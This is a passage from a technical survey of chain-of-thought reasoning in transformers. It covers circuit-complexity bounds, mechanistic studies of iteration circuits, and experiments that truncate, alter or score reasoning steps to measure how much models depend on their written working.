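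The proof fixes some of the input bits to values chosen so that attention nearly always goes to those bits. Each vector in the network, and so each token it writes, then depends on only a few of the remaining input bits. If the chain is short, we can fix those few as well, which determines every token in the chain and the answer while some input bits are still undecided. But parity depends on every bit, so a short chain can't compute it.

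For parity, the obvious chain of running values is therefore as short as possible, up to a constant factor. In tests on strings of up to 500 bits, trained transformers still succeeded when the chain was cut by a constant factor, to about every third running value. The school method for multiplying two N-digit numbers writes about N² digits, but Amiri and colleagues give a method that needs only about N log N tokens.

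These bounds don't depend on any unproven conjecture, but they depend on the attention model and apply to the worst input of each length. David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 that a transformer with a different kind of attention can compute parity without a chain.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different limit. In its model, known as BAPO, wherever the input is cut, the part before the cut can pass on only a fixed number of bits, and the part after it can look up only a fixed number of earlier tokens. All other computation is unlimited. Parity is easy in this model because the first part can pass on its own parity in one bit. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s is hard because the first part would have to pass on a count, which takes more bits as the string gets longer. The paper proves that this majority problem needs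 a chain at least proportional to the length of the input. It proves the same for finding two numbers in a list that cancel out the last one (in arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) and for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links.

Some problems that are hard for a single pass need only a short chain, even when the input is long. Suppose each entry in a list gives the number of another entry, and the task is to follow these pointers for ten hops. In the BAPO model, ten tokens are enough, one for each hop, whether the list has a hundred entries or a million.

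A problem can be hard in the BAPO model and easy for circuits, or the reverse. Majority is hard in the BAPO model, but a TC0 circuit can compute it with one gate. The cups are easy in the BAPO model because only the arrangement after the first part of the list has to be passed on, and seven bits are enough to identify one of 120 arrangements. Circuit depth measures how many operations must happen one after another, while BAPO measures how much information has to get from one part of the text to another. Intermediate tokens can help when either is the limit, so a benefit from chain of thought doesn't by itself show that a task needs a long sequence of dependent steps.

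Tomlinson and colleagues tested their three hard problems on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They used 500 examples of each input size, with sizes ranging from 5 to 101. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as inputs grew. With reasoning on, it solved nearly every problem, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and number-matching problems, but got only about 75% of the larger majority problems right.

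The linear growth fits the theory but doesn't confirm the lower bound, because a model can use more tokens than it needs. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to write exactly 200 words, its accuracy was nearly perfect on the largest number-matching and path problems. They infer that its usual reasoning is wasteful. Limits of 50 and 100 words hurt its accuracy, which is better evidence that some minimum exists, although a model might also do badly with 50 words because it is bad at being brief.

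### Conjectures, training and finite inputs

Much of the theory depends on unproved separations between complexity classes. If TC0 equals NC1, the cups are no longer an example of a problem that requires written steps. If TC0 equals P, a wide enough transformer with a fixed number of layers could in principle do without polynomial-length chains. Few complexity theorists expect either. The separation is proved for fixed-precision transformers, because parity is outside AC0 and a linear-length chain is enough to compute it.

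The theorems are also only about which weights exist. As Merrill and Sabharwal note, if no weights can solve a problem, training can't help, but if some weights can, training may still not find them. For example, a single layer of attention can in principle compare the number of 1s with the number of 0s, but GPT-5.2 without reasoning tokens did no better than guessing on strings of about a hundred bits.

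The most serious practical objection is that real inputs have a maximum length. The theorems about fixed depth say that a network will fail on long enough inputs, and "long enough" might be longer than anything a user would ever type. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how much depth is enough. For any regular language, some transformer can handle inputs of up to n symbols with this many layers:

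```
layers = 4 × log2(n), with the logarithm rounded up, + 5

n = 64:         4 ×  6 + 5 = 29
n = 262,144:    4 × 18 + 5 = 77
```

It does so by combining the input in pairs, as with the cups. A network with 32 layers, which is typical of small language models, could therefore track 64 shuffles without writing anything, and one with 80 layers could track about a quarter of a million. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it leaves out the rounding.)

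Trained networks seem to come reasonably close to this. Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks on a version of the cups task that uses only half of the 120 shuffles. Doubling the length of the list of shuffles required about 4.8 more layers, compared with 4 in the formula. Based on their fitted line, 6 layers could handle about 23 shuffles and 24 layers about 310. Making the network wider helped much less. With 6 layers, making the vectors eight times as long raised the limit from about 9 shuffles to about 30.

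So a model that correctly tracks 50 shuffles may not have needed intermediate tokens, even if TC0 and NC1 are different. But the formula describes a network built for a single task. A language model has to infer the task from the prompt and use the same layers for everything else it does, so it can probably track far fewer shuffles without intermediate tokens than the formula gives.

Depth can also replace written steps on harder problems, though the model may need much more working space. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that 32 layers are enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of 128 points, but their construction also needs n³ filler tokens as working space, where n is the number of points. That is about 2 million tokens here. A model that searches the network in writing would need far fewer tokens, though it would have to produce them one at a time. Complexity theorists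 think that some problems in P, such as computing a circuit's output from its wiring diagram and inputs, can't be solved by any method whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size. If they are right, a few extra layers won't be enough for large circuits, but a transformer could still solve them by writing a chain of tokens whose length is polynomial in the input size.

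## Do trained models learn to repeat a procedure through their tokens?

Small transformers trained on written steps learn something close to a loop. Researchers have looked inside them and found the same parts of the network fetching the next input and applying the same update rule each time the model writes a token. The evidence is weaker for larger models and less artificial tasks, and even the small models can fail when the loop must run longer than it did in training.

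### The iteration head

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of such a circuit in *Iteration Head*. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on three tasks of the same form. The model reads a list of inputs and an end marker, then writes one state for each input. In the copying task, each new state is the input, and in the parity task it is the running parity. In the third task, the model multiplies the previous state by the input, adds 1, and takes the remainder after dividing by 11. Starting from 0, the inputs 3, 5 and 2 give the states 1, 6 and 2.

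To write a new state, the network needs the previous state and the right input. The previous state is already at hand, because it is the token the model has just written. The input is somewhere back in the list, and the network has to work out where. For the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, halfway through the chain, the text looks like this:

```
position    1    2    3    4    5      6    7    8
token       1    0    1    1    end    1    1    ?
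```

The first attention head finds the end marker and retrieves its position, 5. The sub-network in the first layer subtracts this from the current position, 7, and adds 1, which gives 3. The second head then attends to position 3 and retrieves the input there, a 1. The sub-network in the second layer computes the XOR of this input and the previous state, also a 1, and outputs 0. On the next pass the current position is 8, so the same calculation gives 4, the position of the fourth input.

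Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head, although it uses two attention heads. Only its last stage depends on the task, so the attention does the same job for copying as for parity, much as a program's loop can stay the same while the rule inside it changes.

The researchers designed the circuit on paper, then found that training produced it for lists of up to 32 inputs. The first head attended almost entirely to the end marker and the second to the matching input, whatever the inputs were. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers blocked every other attention route, but fell to near chance when they blocked either of these two.

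The circuit also transfers between tasks. Cabannes and colleagues trained a model on copying and then retrained only its last sub-network on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs (passes through the training data), as we would expect if the attention supplies the loop and the last sub-network supplies the rule. In another experiment, learning parity from scratch took about 1,000 epochs, but a model that first spent 200 epochs on the multiply-and-add task needed fewer than 300 in total. Cabannes and colleagues suspect that parity is slow to learn because its many solutions pull the weights in different directions. In the multiply-and-add task, the order of the inputs matters (3, 5, 2 ends in 2, but 2, 5, 3 ends in 8), so methods based on counting don't work.

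Training doesn't always produce this circuit. Networks with short vectors had trouble with the subtraction, and some avoided it by storing each input with its neighbor and attending only to every other position. A one-layer transformer, which can't contain an iteration head, also learned to write correct parity chains, so a correct list of running states doesn't prove that an iteration head produced it.

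### More states and longer lists

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) used a version of the cups task from the previous section with 60 of the 120 shuffles. They trained a model similar to GPT-2 to write the arrangement after each shuffle, then used activation patching to find the parts of the model responsible. Activation patching involves running the model on two prompts that call for different answers, copying one component's output from one run into the other, and measuring how much the prediction changes.

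The parts of the model that mattered hardly changed from one written step to the next. They were mainly the first layer's sub-network at the position of the current shuffle and the last few layers' sub-networks at the position of the latest arrangement. Of the 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of arrangement and shuffle, 60 lead to each new arrangement. The researchers could match 90% of the final layer's units to one particular new arrangement each. The model seems to have learned the rule as something like a table of results, which it uses at every step.

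This meets one of the two conditions for a repeated procedure set out in the first section, that the same machinery should operate in each round. The other was that the procedure should work for more rounds than the training examples contained. After training on lists of up to 20 shuffles, the model did this:

```
shuffles in the list     20     21     22     23     24     25     30
lists correct            99%    98%    87%    53%    24%    9%     0%
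```

A recurrent network trained on the same lengths made no mistakes even at length 30. The rule for the 25th shuffle is the same as for the 5th, so the transformer may be losing its place in the list, though we can't confirm that from the scores alone.

Zhang, Du and colleagues also put false arrangements into the chain. Errors in older arrangements had almost no effect, but when the latest one was false, the model's accuracy on the next dropped to 1.7%. This shows that the model depends heavily on the latest arrangement in the chain, but not quite that it applied its rule to the false one. Applying the rule would have given 0% accuracy, because different arrangements stay different after the same shuffle. Guessing among the 60 possible arrangements would give 1.7%.

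The failure on longer lists isn't inevitable. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to track states through written steps. How far this skill extends beyond the lengths used in training depends on the task's algebraic structure. Repeatedly training the model on its own output extends the skill to longer problems.

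### Why written steps are easier to learn

All these models learned from chains with the correct intermediate states written out. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki show how much this helps. In their version of parity, the answer depends on only some of the bits, and the model has to learn which ones.

Suppose the string has 64 bits and 32 of them affect the answer. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose those 32 bits. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, so it needs some sign that one guess is better than another. The final answer gives almost no such sign. A model that has found 31 of the right bits will be correct half the time, which is no better than a model that has found none. Kim and Suzuki prove that if the gradients contain small worst-case errors, training on final answers alone takes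 a number of updates that grows with the length of the string. With exponentially many training examples, the number of updates becomes exponential too. A standard algebraic method for solving equations finds the right bits quickly, so the difficulty comes from learning from this kind of signal rather than from the computation itself.

Written steps give the model a better training signal. Kim and Suzuki combine the 32 bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until the 31st result is the answer. To get the first result, the model only has to find the right two bits, and 64 bits make 2,016 pairs. The training data contains the correct result for each step, so the error shrinks as soon as attention moves toward the right pair. During training, the model can also be given the correct earlier results when it predicts a later one, which is known as teacher forcing. With teacher forcing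 and enough examples, a one-layer transformer learns every step in a single large update.

Without teacher forcing, the model builds on its own early mistakes, which compound. Kim and Suzuki deal with this by adding a check that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones produce something useful. The model then learns the tree one level at a time, taking five updates for 32 bits.

They also trained small networks under more ordinary conditions, on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. With 32 relevant bits, the networks with teacher forcing or the check solved the problem. A network with neither got better at the intermediate steps but never at the answer. Another network, which generated a chain but was scored only on its final answer, learned nothing. In these experiments, extra steps helped only when the training also gave some indication of what they should contain.

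R1-Zero does not necessarily contradict this, even though DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and not for particular steps, because it began as a language model that had already learned from a huge amount of text. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that human writing and code contain so many examples of multistep reasoning that large models develop circuits for it before any training with rewards begins.

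The transformer in the proof has the XOR rule built in and learns separately for each step which two earlier results to combine. The proof therefore shows that a written procedure is easy to learn, but not that the model learns a loop it could continue on a longer string.

### Written values as variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, used an existing language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and trained it further on written solutions to two tasks. One was long multiplication. The other was to find the path through a grid of numbers with the largest sum, starting at the top left and moving only right or down. The usual method is to fill in a second grid with the best total for reaching each cell:

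```
numbers             best totals
15    5   59         15    20    79
41   61    7         56   117   124
98   60   34        154   214   248
```

Each cell's total is its own number plus the larger of the totals above it and to its left, so the middle cell's total is 61 + 56 = 117. The model repeats this calculation for every cell.

The model was nearly perfect at multiplication when trained with written steps, but when trained to answer directly, it started to struggle with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. Zhu and colleagues then removed words such as "carry" from the multiplication examples, leaving only numbers and symbols. The model did about as well, and sometimes better, so the words helped little for a model trained on this format.

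To test whether the model used the numbers in its working, they changed one at random, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In the working for 8493 × 7, for example, they changed a carry from 2 to 4, and the model's result went from 59,451 to 59,471, as the method requires. Over 9,999 four-digit multiplications, the output matched a simulation of the method 7,383 times, or 74%. About half of the failures, 1,291, came from shortcuts. When multiplying 7967 by 1000, for instance, the model didn't use an altered carry and copied out 7967. Most of the other failures were mistakes in assembling the partial results from their digits or in adding them up.

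The model did even better on the grids, but this test is easier to pass. If we changed the 79 in the example to 72, every later total would stay the same, because the 124 below it depends on the 117. A model that ignored the change would still pass.

The model also had to write down its results at fairly short intervals. When Zhu and colleagues packed the totals of a 5 × 5 grid into fewer tokens, so that the model had to make up to three updates between one token and the next, it got almost none of the larger totals right. They acknowledge that they tested only one small model on two synthetic tasks, and that intermediate results are hard to identify in more realistic problems. The model had also seen up to 90,000 worked solutions for each size of problem, so the results show that it can learn a procedure from examples, but not that it would use one without being taught to.

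### Models that have not been taught a fixed procedure

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites iteration heads as support for the view that large language models use their own text as external memory. That support is indirect, since the circuit comes from two-layer networks. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, give more direct evidence from language models. In controlled arithmetic problems, the models had not computed the answer by the end of the question, and computed the partial answers as they generated text. This suggests that the steps happen in sequence, but not that each step follows the same rule.

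Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, looked for the components Qwen2.5-0.5B uses to solve 32 simple word problems. They copied the output of attention heads from a run with written steps into a run that answered directly, at the point where the answer begins. No single head had much effect, but a group of heads moved the model clearly toward the answer it gave with written steps. Switching off the most influential group cut the number of problems solved with written steps from 21 to 0, while switching off heads at random cut it to 12.

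This doesn't establish that the model runs a loop. The same heads also mattered for bare sums such as 14 + 312, where accuracy fell from 34% to 9%, so at least some of them do general arithmetic. Because Dura and colleagues inserted the outputs only at the final answer, we can't tell whether the heads do the same work at each step. They studied prompted chains in a small model, and say their findings may not carry over to reasoning models.

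The best evidence in reasoning models is in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well models count records scattered through a long passage. Without reasoning, median accuracy across 12 comparisons in 1,000-token passages fell from 100% with three records to 0% with twenty. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all the passage lengths and record counts tested. The models typically listed the records one by one, and in Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, certain attention heads attended to the next record in the passage just before the model wrote it down. These heads behave much like the second head in the circuit that Cabannes and colleagues found.

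The two models also seem to keep a count. A simple classifier could tell how many records Qwen had listed so far with 98% accuracy, using the model's internal vectors at the end of each listed item. When Qwen answered without reasoning, the classifier used the vectors at the records themselves and was only 46% accurate. But this comparison used only chains in which the model had numbered its items, so the vectors might just reflect a number it had recently written. To address this, Shan and colleagues told the models to list the records without numbers, and they report much the same pattern. Their interventions also suggest that the models use the internal count to continue the list. They left out items they couldn't parse and passages in which the model reflected on its own work, so the finding applies to the orderly parts of the reasoning.

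A model can also track a state without carrying it forward. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had Qwen3-8B move files, some of which were locked. The model was occasionally told that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether it was now open or closed, so tracking a lock was a small parity problem. The model tried to move a locked file in 22.8% of its attempts without reasoning and in about 2% with reasoning. Deleting its earlier reasoning before each new turn made almost no difference, as long as the list of events remained. The model could therefore apparently work out the locks afresh each time, whereas the parity program would update its last value. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning reduced the error rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

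Counting and lock-tracking are repetitive by nature, so a repeated rule is easy to look for, but it is much less clear what the rule would be in general reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) analyzes reasoning models sentence by sentence because each token depends on all the earlier ones, which makes the computation hard to take apart. It found that a few sentences have an outsized influence on what follows, typically those in which the model makes a plan or abandons an approach. A plan may well start a loop, such as working through a list of cases, but choosing the plan is not an iteration of that loop.

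## Do reasoning models depend on the steps they write?

Reasoning models depend heavily on their written text when a problem is hard, and their accuracy falls sharply if it is deleted. They depend on some steps more than others. On easy problems, a model often gives the right answer even after a researcher has put an error into its working, and in many chains the answer stops changing long before the text ends. The share of steps that a model uses is uncertain, because every method of measuring it can misclassify a useful step as unused.

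### Removing, cutting and altering

We could test whether a model needs the two sums it writes in the apple problem by deleting both and asking for the answer. We could also keep only the first sum and ask for the answer immediately, or change its result and let the model continue, as in the first section.

Removing the chain of thought shows whether the model can solve the problem without it, but not which parts the model needed. Cutting the chain short shows how much of it is enough to determine the answer, though the rest might have mattered if the opening had contained a mistake. Altering a step is the most direct test of whether later steps depend on earlier ones, but the question is still in the context, so a model that relies on its written steps could detect the error and redo the calculation.

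Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried all of these on an assistant model with 175 billion weights, before reasoning models existed. They used eight multiple-choice tests, on which the model's chains averaged four sentences. They cut each chain after every sentence and recorded how often the answer differed from the one the full chain gave. Four of the tests show the range:

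```
                          accuracy         accuracy      answers that differ
                          without chain    with chain    (average over all cuts)
AQuA (algebra)                28%             43%              44%
LogiQA (logic)                42%             43%              26%
HellaSwag (text endings)      71%             66%              12%
ARC Easy (science)            96%             96%               2%
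```

The model could answer nearly all the ARC Easy questions without a chain, and cutting the chain rarely changed its answers. On AQuA, the chain improved accuracy a lot, and cutting it often changed the answer. The LogiQA and HellaSwag results show that a model can depend on its text without benefiting from it. On LogiQA, the chain barely improved accuracy, yet cutting it changed about a quarter of the answers, and on HellaSwag the full chain lowered accuracy.

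Altering a step gave much the same ranking of tests. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of the population that owns at least four. When the altered text gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and then chose 4.67%, which was also wrong. On most tests, larger models depended less on their chains than smaller ones did, which suggests that dependence reflects how hard a problem is for a particular model.

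### What models can do with no reasoning tokens

Current models can do some surprisingly long calculations without writing anything. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, switched off the reasoning of several models and made them answer at once. After seeing ten solved examples, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers correctly 90.6% of the time. (The much smaller Qwen model in the previous section failed completely at this size when trained to answer directly.)

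On another test, adapted from one by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the same model scored close to 0%. Each problem contained only five to seven arithmetic operations, but they were nested, so each needed the result of the one inside it. In a long multiplication, most of the digit products don't depend on one another, so a network can compute them in parallel, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, seven operations in a row is a short chain for a network with dozens of layers. The model seems to have failed because it hadn't learned to use its layers in this way, rather than because it had too few.

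Training can change which problems a model needs written steps to solve, so a later version may not need steps that the current one needs. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Deng and colleagues gradually removed a model's written steps during training. Afterward, the model solved more than half of the GSM8K word problems with no visible reasoning.

Reasoning models still depend heavily on the steps they write when solving competition mathematics. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) let open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights finish their chains, then erased the chains and asked for the answers. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on the AIME exam and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

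Some of this loss in accuracy comes from removing a written answer rather than a long computation. When He and colleagues kept only the first part of a chain, the remaining accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain didn't reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did. A model that only has to find the answer in a finished text doesn't need the sentences in order, though it may well have needed that order while writing them.

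He and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that avoids this problem. A network run a fixed number of times is still a shallow circuit, in the sense used in the section on complexity, so without its chain a model can do no better than the best shallow circuit. They call that circuit's accuracy the ceiling of the task. If a model with a chain beats the ceiling, no shallow circuit could have written chains even approximately like the model's own. The tokens must have built on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the length of the input. This establishes serial dependence without looking inside the network or editing any step.

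The argument works only where the ceiling is known. For the version of the cups task with 60 shuffles, the ceiling is no better than guessing, assuming that TC0 is smaller than NC1. He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 shuffles. The models solved every length with their chains, but their accuracy fell to the guessing rate of 1 in 60 when the chains were erased. Nobody knows the ceiling for MATH-500 or AIME. The large drops there show that these models need their text, but they don't show that every model would need a long series of dependent steps to solve the problems.

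### When the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning chains off after each sentence, made the model answer at each point, and measured its confidence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They excluded problems a model could solve without its chain, and chains that added little to its confidence.

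Confidence usually jumped within a single sentence instead of climbing gradually. In gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary. Its position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. From then on the answer stayed the same, although the model often went on writing doubts and checks of the result.

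Before the boundary, the text clearly had an effect. In many chains, the model had fairly high confidence in one or more other answers before dropping them. These chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

If the rest of the text doesn't contribute to the answer, the software should be able to stop the model at the boundary. Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize the boundary from the model's internal vectors. They report that this shortens chains by up to 55% with negligible loss. That figure is the best median saving among their combinations of model and benchmark, and the paper's conclusion gives a lower figure of up to 35%. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the quickest setting saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the model's usual accuracy, while a more cautious setting saved 26% and kept 98%. On the logic puzzles, stopping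 early saved only 6% of the tokens and reduced accuracy from 97% to 86%.

The later text can also affect the answer. In gpt-oss-20b's chains for the 2025 AIME, Scalena and colleagues changed half of the numbers after the boundary by small random amounts, and the model still gave its original answer 72% of the time. When they changed half of the numbers before the boundary instead, it gave its original answer only 27% of the time. This suggests that the earlier text matters more, but the comparison is uneven. In the first test, the model still had a clean copy of everything up to the boundary. In the second, they had deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no clean copy of the working.

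We can also identify the boundary only in hindsight. Suppose a model settles on an answer, then checks it, finds nothing wrong and correctly leaves it unchanged. If the check had overturned the answer, the boundary would probably have fallen there, and we would count the check as part of the useful reasoning. We therefore can't tell much about whether checking is worthwhile from the finding that later steps rarely change an answer that has already reached its final value.

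Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later tokens are useless. Asking for an answer pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating, and the later text could affect its confidence or how it handles follow-up questions. Later text may also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) uses similar cuts to look for such cases. It asks for an answer every 512 tokens, in a separate branch so that the main chain is undisturbed, and selects chains that had a correct answer within 2,048 tokens but ended with a wrong one.

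Individual chains differ as much as models do in how much the answer depends on the written steps. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) tracks the chance of a correct answer over the course of a chain. It includes two examples from Qwen2.5 models in which the text looked relevant throughout. In one, the chance rose when the model identified a symmetry in the problem and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. In the other, nearly the whole chain made no progress, and the final answer of 80 appears to have been a lucky guess.

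### Changing one step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, find that models follow altered steps much more often on problems they find difficult. They took problems that a model had solved correctly and altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through its chain. They then deleted the rest and let the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or swapped an operation, while others inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The problems came from GSM8K, from the exam questions in MMLU and from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the share of continuations that, by Jia and Mu's labels, followed the error to a wrong answer:

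```
                        GSM8K     MMLU      BBH
Gemma-2-9B               3.9%     22.3%     40.9%
Llama-3.1-8B            12.4%     62.8%     65.5%
R1-Distill-Qwen-7B       5.1%      2.7%     16.8%
```

With its chains unaltered, Gemma got 86.5% of the GSM8K problems right, 74.8% of MMLU and 57.9% of BBH, so it followed errors more often on the tests it was worse at. But the type of alteration also differed between tests, because only the GSM8K chains had their numbers changed. To separate the two factors, Jia and Mu also changed numbers in the chains for BBH's multistep arithmetic problems. Gemma then gave a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% for changed numbers on GSM8K. The size of the change made little difference.

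R1-Distill, the only one of the three built for reasoning, followed errors much less often than the other two on MMLU and BBH. Jia and Mu attribute this to checking behavior it learned in training, and its text often contained explicit corrections. This makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret, because a model that corrects the mistake in an altered step has used that step, yet it gives the same answer as a model that ignores its own text.

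Jia and Mu tried to distinguish these cases by having another language model classify the continuations. Among the continuations that ended correctly, the share classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the instructions. Wrong answers were easier to classify, but the labels were still imperfect. In a random sample of BBH continuations, human annotators judged that 24% had followed the error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The annotators' figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, which puts the three benchmarks in the same order as the automatic labels did.

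A wrong answer can be ambiguous too. Among 29 MMLU subjects, Gemma followed errors least often in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most often in "global facts" (53.7%), but recalling a fact doesn't take a series of dependent calculations. When a model's recall of a fact is weak, a confident false claim in its own text may be enough to change its answer. That would show that the text influences the answer, but not that one step computed something the next step needed. The arithmetic result is better evidence of such dependence, although the test counted any wrong answer, whether or not it followed from the altered number.

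*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which a step counts only if changing it leads the model to the particular answer that follows from the change. The prompts contain invented facts that the model has to link together. Suppose a prompt says that the guard of Bem is Tol, the guard of Tol is Rix and the guard of Nup is Sen, and asks for the guard of Bem's guard. The model should write Tol and then Rix. If we change the written Tol to Nup, a model that depends on that step should answer Sen. The prompts in the study had two to six links.

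Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 such edits. This is strong serial dependence, above the 74% that Zhu, Wang and Sui found for multiplication in a smaller model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then tried activation patching. They left the text unchanged but copied in internal vectors from a run in which the model had written the other name. When they patched their main test layer, the eighth of 36, the model gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they patched unrelated positions. As an approximate upper limit, they patched the underlying fact in the prompt and regenerated the chain, which produced the predicted answer 83% of the time.

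Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much the written steps matter. For serial dependence, it is at least as plausible that patching understates how much they matter. Patching one layer leaves the original name in the text and the original vectors in the layers below, where later positions can still read them, whereas editing replaces the name everywhere. Serial dependence is about whether later steps use a written result, so changing what is written tests it more directly. Patching does have the advantage of not putting a step in the text that contradicts the facts in the prompt.

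Under patching, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer 68% of the time on problems with two links but only 30% of the time on problems with six, while Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. This suggests that harder problems don't always make a model rely more on its text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted only runs with correct answers in the required format, and the small model produced these in only 120 of 250 cases, so it may have solved the long problems without relying on its written steps. A model probably relies most on its text when a problem is too hard to solve in one pass but easy enough for it to follow the steps.

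### Scoring every step

The experiments so far alter a few steps per chain. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to give every step a score. They slightly change the numbers in a step, ask for the answer right after it and see how far the model's confidence in its original final answer moves. They do this with the earlier steps intact, and again with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed as well. The score is the average of the two effects, ignoring their direction. With invented figures:

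```
                         step intact    step changed    difference
earlier steps intact         0.90           0.88           0.02
earlier steps changed        0.40           0.10           0.30

score = (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16
```

The second row is meant to detect steps whose results appear twice in the text. Corrupting one copy has no effect while the other is intact, but the model can still use that step when the rest of the text is unreliable.

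Most scores are tiny. For a 7-billion-weight R1-Distill model on AIME problems, the average was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a competition mathematics benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, which is unexpected if the models use those calculations as working memory.

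This is partly because the method asks for the final answer right after each step, when a long solution may have barely begun. Suppose the first of twenty steps finds a length that every later step uses. Whether that length is right or wrong, the model can't yet give the final answer with any confidence, so the step scores close to zero. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) object that methods that score steps by progress toward the answer may undervalue preparatory work. This objection applies here too, so the shares of decorative steps are probably overestimates.

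Zhao and colleagues also deleted steps from finished chains and asked for the answer again. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But deleting a step from a finished chain doesn't undo its effect on the steps that follow. If we delete "23 − 20 = 3" and keep "3 + 6 = 9", the chain still contains the answer, though the model may have needed the first equation to write the second. Li, Bai and colleagues also raise this problem.

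The same weakness helps explain an apparent conflict about late steps. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps tend to score higher, while Scalena and colleagues find that steps after the commitment boundary rarely matter. A late sentence that restates the result adds nothing when everything before it is intact, but it can keep the answer correct when the earlier numbers are wrong. Only Zhao and colleagues' method gives the sentence credit for this.

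Training a model to write less is a better test of whether the deleted text was needed, because the model then has to solve new problems with shorter chains. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 chains from which they had removed half the steps. Its accuracy on held-out competition problems stayed at 88%, while its reasoning shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488 (the paper reports the reduction as 66%). On GSM8K, the chains became a fifth shorter and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. So a good part of the original text was unnecessary, at least for a model with some extra training, though the original model may still have used it.

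Some self-checks seem to have no effect on the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues changed numbers in the working before a check but left the check itself correct. In some chains, the model used the wrong numbers instead of the check and gave a wrong answer. The researchers then shifted the internal vectors for the check in the direction typical of high-scoring steps. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases. The correct information was already in the text, and whether the model used it depended on its internal processing.

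Li, Bai and colleagues change the model instead of the text. For each step, they briefly train a copy of the model to make it less likely to write that step. They then give the copy only the text before the step and measure how much the training changed its confidence in the answer the original model would have given at that point. Later steps can't compensate for the change, but the written step isn't in the context either, so the measurement concerns the internal computation behind the step and can't show whether later passes read the tokens. The scores are useful for shortening chains, since training with them cut the average length of two R1-Distill models' responses by up to 62% while raising their average accuracy on mathematics.

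### Incomplete accounts and unused ones

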